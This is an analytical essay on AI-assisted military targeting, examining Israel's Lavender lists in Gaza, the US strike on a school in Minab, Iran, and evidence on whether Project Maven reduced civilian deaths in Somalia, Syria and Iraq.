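The threshold for targeting someone moved. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that the size of the list depended on where they set the threshold. Suppose the sample came from a stricter list of 20,000 names, of which 2,000 (10%) were wrong. If 30% of the next 17,000 names were wrong, the full list of 37,000 would contain 7,100 mistakes, an error rate of 19%.

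Another problem is the definition of a militant. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". If the people who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they would have counted Lavender as correct when it flagged a civil defence worker.

Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90% of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list were correct, the program had found 33,300 militants. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if the program had missed very few people in either group.

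How many of these people the army attacked is even harder to establish. B. spoke of thousands. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs. But according to the other officers, the army first approved the sweeping use of the lists at about the time E. said the bombing stopped. A further source said the army came to include everyone on Lavender's list only after several weeks. These accounts conflict, and no published figures settle the question.

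The size of the list didn't force anyone to check names in 20 seconds either. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The Post reported that the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If 100 had been on duty at any time, they could have spent an hour on each name and finished in just over two weeks. This overstates the time available, because they also had to do much other work, including locating people and vetting Gospel's targets. But another officer told Abraham that nobody wanted to invest manpower and time in a junior militant, so the army seems to have kept the checks short because it saw little value in more careful ones.

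### The army's account and later reporting

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

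The first part of the denial is hard to accept. In 2023 the head of an AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit lectured on a system that detects "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Three people familiar with Lavender also described its scores to the Post. The claim about directives is more plausible, since directives can require independent checks that some officers skip.

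The Post reported that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human work to confirm a prediction by Lavender. The army reduced this to one when the war began. In some cases soldiers attacked without any confirmation, and at times they only had to establish that the target was male. One person familiar with the work thought halving the requirement was acceptable in a war, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work".

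Citing the Post, Kahn and colleagues write that the reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They are right that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but the Post's sources also confirm that checks were sometimes as cursory as B. described. Such checks are compatible with their point about confidence levels, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate for junior militants has little reason to require a longer check.

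The commanders' other threshold, the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill, may have mattered more than Lavender's errors. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. With a limit of 15, a thousand strikes could kill up to 15,000 bystanders within the rule. If Lavender had made no mistakes, the army would have had no reason for 100 of those strikes, and the maximum would have been 1,500 lower. Reducing the limit to five would have lowered it by 10,000. These figures are maximums, not estimates of actual deaths. The army denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually.

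Officers also had to estimate how many people were in a building, and this step could be hasty too. A soldier told the Post that his unit had used a simple formula for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby mast and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

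In a district of 400 people, 100 phones would give a green light. But if only 60% of those present had a phone that was switched on, about 167 people would be there, or 42% of the population rather than 25%. Young children rarely have phones, and many people in Gaza could not charge theirs. The soldier thought that calling residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

Outside critics have gone further than the soldiers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview by the German site Netzpolitik with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. How far one accepts that conclusion depends partly on whose description of the checks one believes.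 Lavender was a source of leads if analysts examined every name as the directives require, but if they checked only for a male voice, its output in effect determined who counted as a militant.

### Does speed save lives?

Supporters of faster targeting argue that it shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the sooner Israel can find and remove enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. Klare reports that US officers valued Maven because it let them disable Iranian forces faster than Iran could rebuild them. Speed can also make a single strike safer. A launcher destroyed within minutes cannot fire again, and a two-minute-old image shows who is standing nearby more reliably than one from the previous day.

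The argument is strongest for targets that do immediate harm and are hard to replace, such as an air defence battery, and weaker for junior militants asleep at home. The fighting in Gaza was still going on after fourteen months and tens of thousands of strikes. Nobody can know how long a slower campaign would have taken, but B. expected the bombing to help Hamas recruit for years to come.

The objection to speed is that it changes what people work towards. A soldier at the Israeli target centre said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate", and that there was no time to look into each one. An officer, B., said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. When the number of attacks fell, another officer added about 1,200 names, on his own initiative, to the software that tracked when people came home. He later thought this was a serious decision for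 someone of his rank to make.

Such pressure can arise without AI. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the missing targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. This is a critic's interpretation, and a wider definition of what counted as a target also helped to increase the number. Still, the exchange shows that slow target approval had limited the bombing, at least briefly.

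The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is less dangerous in this respect, because dismissing a target counts as much as choosing one. But wrong decisions also count as much as correct ones. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army who wants Western armed forces to adopt AI, called AI a game-changer for pace but did not think it was one for quality.

In earlier wars in Gaza, a shortage of worthwhile targets had unintentionally limited the bombing. By 2023, according to a senior Israeli officer, the army was producing targets faster than it attacked them. One of Abraham's sources said that when a strike fell through, the officer moved on because another 36,000 targets were waiting. According to E., the mass strikes on junior militants ended because the army needed to keep enough bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah.

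## Why did a US strike hit a school in Minab, and what part did AI play?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than a hundred children. US forces were attacking a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The school building had once been part of the base, and the American target database still listed it as a military site. The outdated information was older than Project Maven, so AI did not create the error. AI may have made people less likely to catch it, but the evidence for this comes from press accounts of an inquiry the Pentagon has not released.

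The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the US military's investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible for the strike. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), senators wrote that the reported death toll would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm in war, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Iranian officials told reporters that at least 175 people had died. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County revised an earlier Iranian total of 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard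 review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults, which may come from mistaking the earlier total for the number of children. The prosecutor and Airwars both worked from lists of names, so their totals are probably the most accurate.

### A base building becomes a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times' analysis of the images also found that the watchtowers near the building had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls had turned blue and pink.

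It is unclear exactly when the school opened, but by 2018 a commercial satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. This detail comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, summarised in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard.

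The school was also easy to find without satellite imagery. It had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times, and it appeared in Iranian business listings.

### The target record stays the same

The Pentagon keeps its authoritative target records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. A more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report.

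When the DIA's data reached US Central Command, which was running the war, it labelled the school as a military target. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

Accounts differ on whether anyone had looked at the record in the meantime. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that once a building is in the database, analysts may not review it again until someone considers striking it. But The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Senator Tim Kaine likewise wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school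 "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). The second version is more troubling because revalidation may make an outdated record look recently checked.

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The playground was already visible from above by then, so if the report is right, old images alone do not explain the mistake. Either nobody studied the images closely, or someone did and took the playground for part of the base.

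### The analyst's note of 2019

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the MIDB, so the information never reached the commanders who later chose targets. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the MIDB.

This was probably the best chance to prevent the strike, since it came almost seven years beforehand, when nobody was in a hurry. The analyst did the hard part by spotting the change, but apparently nobody was required to do the clerical job of entering it in the right database.

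The evidence for the note is fairly good. The Decoder credits the story to the Los Angeles Times but also mentions a reply the DIA gave to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg reports may share one origin. CNN's sources also described an analyst's observation in an unconnected tool, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a detailed summary of a CNN report of 7 July.

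The note's wording, which is not public, affects how much the lost connection mattered. If the note said only that there was a new wall of unknown purpose, it was a reason to look again, but if it said the building was now a school, it was a reason to take the building off the target list at once. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such doubts, and what happens to a target after someone raises one.

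### Commanders bypass the warnings

Both the MIDB and MARS contained warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. A senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list, so somebody with authority accepted the old information.

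Several other outlets carried this story, including The New Arab in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They all relied on CNN and its three anonymous sources, so their articles do not strengthen the claim.

The analysts had thousands of records to update before the war and could not finish. They started with moving targets and places that posed an immediate threat to US forces. Fixed sites such as the naval base had lower priority, and the information on the base was still more than ten years old when the war began.

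Updating in this order made sense, because a missile launcher can move and fire while a building stays where it is. But for the same reason, commanders could have postponed the strike on the building until someone had looked at a new image. Boats and personnel might have left the base after the first attacks if commanders had waited. Whether that risk was acceptable depends on how likely the old record was to be wrong, and the warning was the only available sign of that.

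The reports do not show how many records carried a warning. If nearly all the Iranian ones did, an officer could not have used the warnings to tell which records were most likely to be wrong, and may have come to see them as routine, as some F-35 crews did with false alerts from ALIS. Still, following the warning would very probably have been enough to catch this error, given what the December 2025 image showed.

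### The last checks before launch

US forces have further checks that should catch a bad record. If the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

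Reviewers normally look at a target once more in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have computer vision software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor. The weakness of this arrangement is that the software is good at finding subtle changes but runs only after a person has noticed something. It is not publicly known whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab.

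Cuts under Hegseth had also reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, reached a similar judgement on professional grounds, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

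### The case that people were to blame

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists years before a war. They said the base was a deliberate target, chosen in advance and probably taken from a list that Central Command had kept for decades, while AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data programs were responsible, but officials who spoke to The New York Times a week earlier also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

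This account is right only if the building was on the list before any AI was involved, and if people's later failure to correct the record had nothing to do with AI. The first condition is almost certainly met. There is also a close precedent from 1999, long before such software existed. The CIA gave the US military wrong targeting data, based partly on outdated maps, and an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was stretched thin.

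The second condition is much less certain. Albergotti's article appeared in March, before investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. His sources described how reviewers normally work, which is weak evidence of what they did in this case.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than people and an internet search would have turned up the school. This is plausible for a system set up to search the web and compare images for every target. Central Command does not seem to have had such a system in February. The software it had was in use on the day of the strike, and there is no report that it flagged the school.

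### The case that AI contributed

Bloomberg reported in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry, that staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, as well as outdated intelligence and old images. Staff used the Maven Smart System to build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes, a task that once took hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not for Minab.

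Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes too far. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone, and AI is only one of several causes in the account that follows. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

Over-reliance on the software was a cause only if someone skipped or shortened a check because they believed the software had done it, and if the full check would probably have revealed the school. The second condition is easy to accept, but the first requires evidence of what people were thinking. Investigators may have good evidence of this because they interviewed service members involved in the strike, but outsiders cannot see the interviews. The main alternative explanation is time pressure, since an officer who had to approve a long list before the war began might have skipped the same check without trusting Maven at all.

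The claim about staffing needs similar support. For it to hold, a team of ten would have had to review this site and know something about it that the targeting staff did not. This is quite possible, since the job of such teams is to know where civilians are. But no public account shows that the full team would have reviewed every target on the first day's list.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. "Recommended" could mean two things. A model might have misidentified the building as military from an image, a recognition error like those with trees and rocks in Afghanistan. Or the software might have taken an existing target from the database and ranked it highly for attack. The reports about the DIA's label make the second much more likely, which would mean the software worked as intended but used bad information.

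### What the companies say

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This would be correct if Maven displayed the record accurately and nobody had asked Palantir for software that checks intelligence. But if Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and Palantir had never promised that, someone had failed to explain what the system did.

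Reports differ on where the warnings appeared. The New Arab places them in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", while Harici places them in the database. Palantir has a strong defence if officers saw the warnings in Maven and approved the target anyway. But if Maven imported the record without the warnings, the software removed the one sign that something might be wrong, and the company would bear part of the blame. No public account settles which happened, but the inquiry could easily find out from the system's logs.

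Maven used Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected in *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) that someone who doesn't know how a model was used can't know whether the principle was obeyed.

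The objection is a little too strong. Amodei could reasonably infer that a person approved the strike, because military procedures require human approval and CNN's report supports the inference. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he also believed this. But human approval was never really in dispute, and it does not show how carefully anyone checked the target.

Descriptions of Claude's general role also conflict. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Claude could have contributed to this strike only if someone used it on this site, for instance to summarise the file, and the summary left out or played down a reason for doubt. There is no public evidence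 for or against this.

The accounts that blame people and those that blame AI conflict less than their headlines suggest. Semafor's sources mostly explain how the error got into the list, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody removed it. On present evidence, the first explanation is well supported and the second is plausible.

### How software can make an old record look checked

In 2003, a planner who wanted to strike a building on an old list would have had to request images, find the building on them, work out the coordinates and write up a file. This took hours. None of these steps was meant to check whether the building was still military, but someone who spends an hour looking at pictures of a building may well notice a painted football pitch.

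Now suppose software reads the record, marks the site on a map, and adds the coordinates and a suitable weapon. A language model might write a short summary, "Revolutionary Guard naval facility", from the same record. The officer sees a map, a summary and a weapon recommendation that all agree. They look like separate pieces of evidence, but they all come from one entry. The software has copied the record accurately, but it has also removed the hour in which somebody might have noticed the pitch.

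A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 old records are wrong, and each target passes three checks that each catch 80% of errors. The number of errors that survive depends on what the people doing the checks look at:

| What the three checks use | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 20 × 0.2³ = 0.16 |
| One independent source; two checks use the old record | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |
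| All three use the old record | 20 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. However many people check against the record that contains the error, they can't find it that way. A single check against a new image removes most of the errors.

Better object recognition would not have solved this problem by itself, because a detector can mark a building correctly without showing who uses it. A more precise weapon would not have helped either, since the missiles appear to have hit the place US officers had aimed at.

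### What changed in Maven afterwards

After the strike, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Palantir told Bloomberg that the new functions can "identify factors that would disqualify a target". The military also added more intelligence from public sources and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before authorising a strike.

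Palantir helped add these functions, which suggests that such checks were technically feasible and that the military could probably have asked for them earlier. This does not prove that Palantir was at fault before, since companies often make a product safer after an accident they did not cause.

The changes fit the Minab case well. A search of public sources could have found the school's website or business listing, and a comparison of images could have shown the wall and the playground. In comments to the Los Angeles Times, some targeting experts had proposed a similar check that would automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

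Flags would also save a great deal of work. In the example above, suppose the software flags 18 of the 20 wrong records and 10% of the 980 correct ones. Reviewers would have 116 flags to examine, and about one in six would point to a real error. At half an hour each, 20 reviewers would finish in about three hours, whereas re-vetting all 1,000 targets would take them 25 hours. Neither the real rates nor any test results for the new functions are public.

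Public sources are also incomplete and can be falsified. A village clinic without a website may produce no flag, and an opponent could list a command post as a school online to protect it. False listings are less serious as long as a person examines each flag, because they would take up reviewers' time but wouldn't automatically remove the command post from the target list.

The larger limit is that Maven cannot correct outdated information in the authoritative database, the MIDB. Pentagon officials also stress that it does not select or remove targets on its own. There is good reason to keep Maven from editing the records, because if it could, its mistakes would become official. But after Maven flags a building as a possible school, somebody still has to confirm that it is one and get the MIDB record changed. Until then, anyone who uses the database without Maven's new checks will still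 find a military target listed there.

This is close to what happened in 2019, when an analyst spotted the change but the database stayed the same. But the new flags appear in the software that officers use to plan strikes, and a message that a building has a school's website is harder to dismiss than a general reminder to recheck old intelligence. Officers can still dismiss it, as commanders dismissed the warnings in February.

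## Has AI-assisted targeting reduced harm to civilians?

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to the Maven Smart System that are meant to stop US forces from hitting civilians by mistake. Supporters of military AI have long argued that better recognition would prevent such mistakes. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published what seems to be the first attempt to test this claim across a series of strikes. They found that civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there. But US strike rules had also changed, and outsiders don't know which strikes used AI. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that AI has either reduced or increased civilian harm.

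### The case for fewer mistakes

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians by mistake because, for example, they mistake a farmer for a fighter, overlook a child beside a vehicle or aim at the wrong place. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) uses thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify which mistakes led to harm, so that developers could design AI to prevent them. In one incident, a pilot linked a report of a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces there.

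Software could plausibly help with each of these. It doesn't get tired, and it can scan the edges of an image while an analyst studies the middle. In Katrina Manson's book, Maven detected the shepherd much faster than the analyst did. A program could also warn a pilot that a target's coordinates match a friendly position. If people receive such warnings before they fire, and act on them, fewer strikes should go wrong.

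Palantir's sales case includes the claim that its technology protects civilians. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the two organisations' findings. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a new focus for the company. Doubters quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* say technology is no substitute for professional judgement. The Pentagon has nonetheless cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence while making greater use of AI, including Maven, to limit civilian harm, The Intercept reported in July 2026.

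The supporters' claim is about mistakes per strike, but the total number of civilians killed also depends on the number of strikes. If software halved the deaths per strike but led to three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars has records of US strikes in the country since 2007, including those the United States has declared and those local sources attribute to it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses these records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures in the first three rows below are from Bot Mutiny, and the last row is derived from them.

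| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike.

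The second part of the increase is also less certain than the first, because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap as large as the one from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 would arise by chance roughly one time in four.

The death counts are also uncertain. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running summary, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007. The summary counts only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as at least fair, so the comparison presumably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its records. Other forces may also have carried out some of the strikes. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* raises this problem for Airwars' 2023 figures, though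 it should matter less for 2015 to 2019, because the United States declared most of the strikes in the data for those years.

The official figures are no better as a check. On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived, a US strike near El Buur killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam (Pulitzer Center, 2023). US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and admitted the two deaths only a year later (The Intercept, 2019). It does not seem to be publicly known whether Maven's software played any part. As of early 2020, these were the only civilian deaths the command had acknowledged from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia.

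### What else changed in 2017

Shabibi names several other possible causes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The government loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors.

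The timing suggests that the new rules strongly affected the number of strikes. Amnesty International counted 14 US air strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The largest increase therefore came in 2017, when Maven was present for a few weeks at most. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* places the dramatic increase directly after the March directive.

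Maven's effect on deaths per strike is harder to separate from that of the looser rules. Suppose the rules alone would have raised the share of strikes that harmed civilians from 1 in 7 to 1 in 4, and Maven then lowered it to 1 in 5. Airwars would have recorded the same figures if the rules had made no difference and Maven had raised the share from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, so the comparison doesn't establish whether Maven raised or lowered it. The "before" period also doesn't represent the old rules very well, since its last nine months fell under the new ones.

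Maven may also have had hardly any effect in Somalia at first, because special operators there disconnected the early algorithms. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that the first generation of models was less than 30% accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. But a before-and-after comparison should count strikes made while the software was disconnected as "before", since Maven could not have affected them. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of the article, points out that the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so nobody outside the military can make this correction.

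Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reading of the data, and a much weaker claim than that Maven caused harm. The headline, that civilian deaths rose when the military introduced AI, is accurate about the order of events but may lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise. According to the article, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases.

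The data suggests that Maven did not reduce harm to civilians enough to offset the looser rules. It is compatible with Maven having modestly reduced harm, modestly increased it or had no effect.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving their friend Barakat Barakat home in an olive-green van. The three had spent the day working at an olive press.

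Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, citing Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR (2023) that he carried a wounded friend to the side of the road and that further airstrikes hit them there. Both cousins died. Barakat lost his right hand and some use of his left.

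The Pentagon said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, but the account it gave NPR (2020) contained no evidence that they were combatants or meant to threaten the troops. A 14-page military review, discussed in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, considered evidence from NPR and Airwars and still concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. NPR sued for the files and said they showed flaws in that conclusion. The Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

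As far as anyone knows, Maven made no mistake at Barisha. It detected a real vehicle, and the dispute is over who was inside, which a vehicle detector cannot determine. If Barakat's account is true, better recognition may have led to this strike, because the van might have driven past unharmed if nobody had noticed it, although a helicopter crew could have spotted it a moment later anyway. If the van had instead carried fighters coming to al-Baghdadi's aid, detecting it would have been very valuable.

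The case shows a gap in the supporters' argument. Better recognition prevents mistaken strikes when it helps people recognise civilians, but if it only finds more vehicles, a commander has more decisions to make, often in a hurry, about who is inside them. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, more than six years after the raid, so public debate about the van before then couldn't take it into account.

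### A death in al-Qaim

After a drone attack killed three US troops in Jordan, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. A missile destroyed a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who had stepped outside after hearing the noise and was standing next to the car.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. The military has since acknowledged killing al-Rawi. If AI helped select that car, he is the first civilian any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Independent.

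The investigators asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process" and that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The command had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of likely civilian harm, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

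Airwars considers the two answers contradictory. Both could be true, but only if the first is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. An investigator will find no indication of AI in a file that never mentions software, even if someone used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, concluded that the military is not keeping records of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. Other possible explanations are that the software's logs exist but nobody has linked them to the files on civilian deaths, or that the spokesperson had no access to them. In each case, people investigating harm could not learn whether AI had contributed to it.

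Even complete logs might show no software error in this case. Al-Rawi was beside the car, which may well have been the intended target. If so, the error would be overlooking a bystander or expecting the street to stay empty, and the relevant question would be whether any software was being used to detect people nearby.

The military reported damage to its targets much sooner than it acknowledged civilian deaths. Within two days, defence officials told CNN that the strikes had destroyed or damaged 84 of 85 targets (Liebermann and Bertrand, 2024). Almost eleven months after the strikes, and following a report from Airwars, the task force in charge accepted in CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) that they had probably killed two civilians. The report gave a combined total for al-Qaim and a site in Syria. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection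 with United States Military Operations* (2025) then listed one death, at al-Qaim, and noted that the unit involved had neither interviewed witnesses nor visited the site. The delay was partly because damaged buildings are easier to see from the air than dead bystanders.

### Checking the answer afterwards

Larry Lewis founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says the biggest risk with AI in targeting is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than the usual question of whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster, and a force that doesn't assess the results cannot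 tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

The strikes at Barisha and al-Qaim support his view. The military reviewed both, but it could not establish whether AI had been involved at al-Qaim. A review that leaves out the AI tools can establish that someone died without helping anyone improve those tools.

The main problem with his argument is that a review can protect people from later strikes only if it is finished before those strikes happen. If reviews took as long as the one for al-Qaim, the first lesson from the war with Iran would have come about ten months after the first 38 days of strikes. During a campaign like that, whoever approves each strike is the only safeguard against repeating an error, so it still matters a good deal whether a person makes that decision and how carefully.

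Lewis also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. The changes to Maven after Minab are consistent with his claim.

### What a fair test would need

To find out whether AI reduces civilian harm, someone would have to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not. This requires records of every strike, including those that harmed no civilians:

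| Record | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| Which software found, checked or ranked the target, and which version | To separate AI-assisted strikes from others |
| Whether staff had already found the target without it | To separate new targets from old ones that the software only displayed |
| The place, the rules in force and the time available | To compare similar strikes |
| Strikes that someone called off, and why | To count harm that the software helped to prevent |
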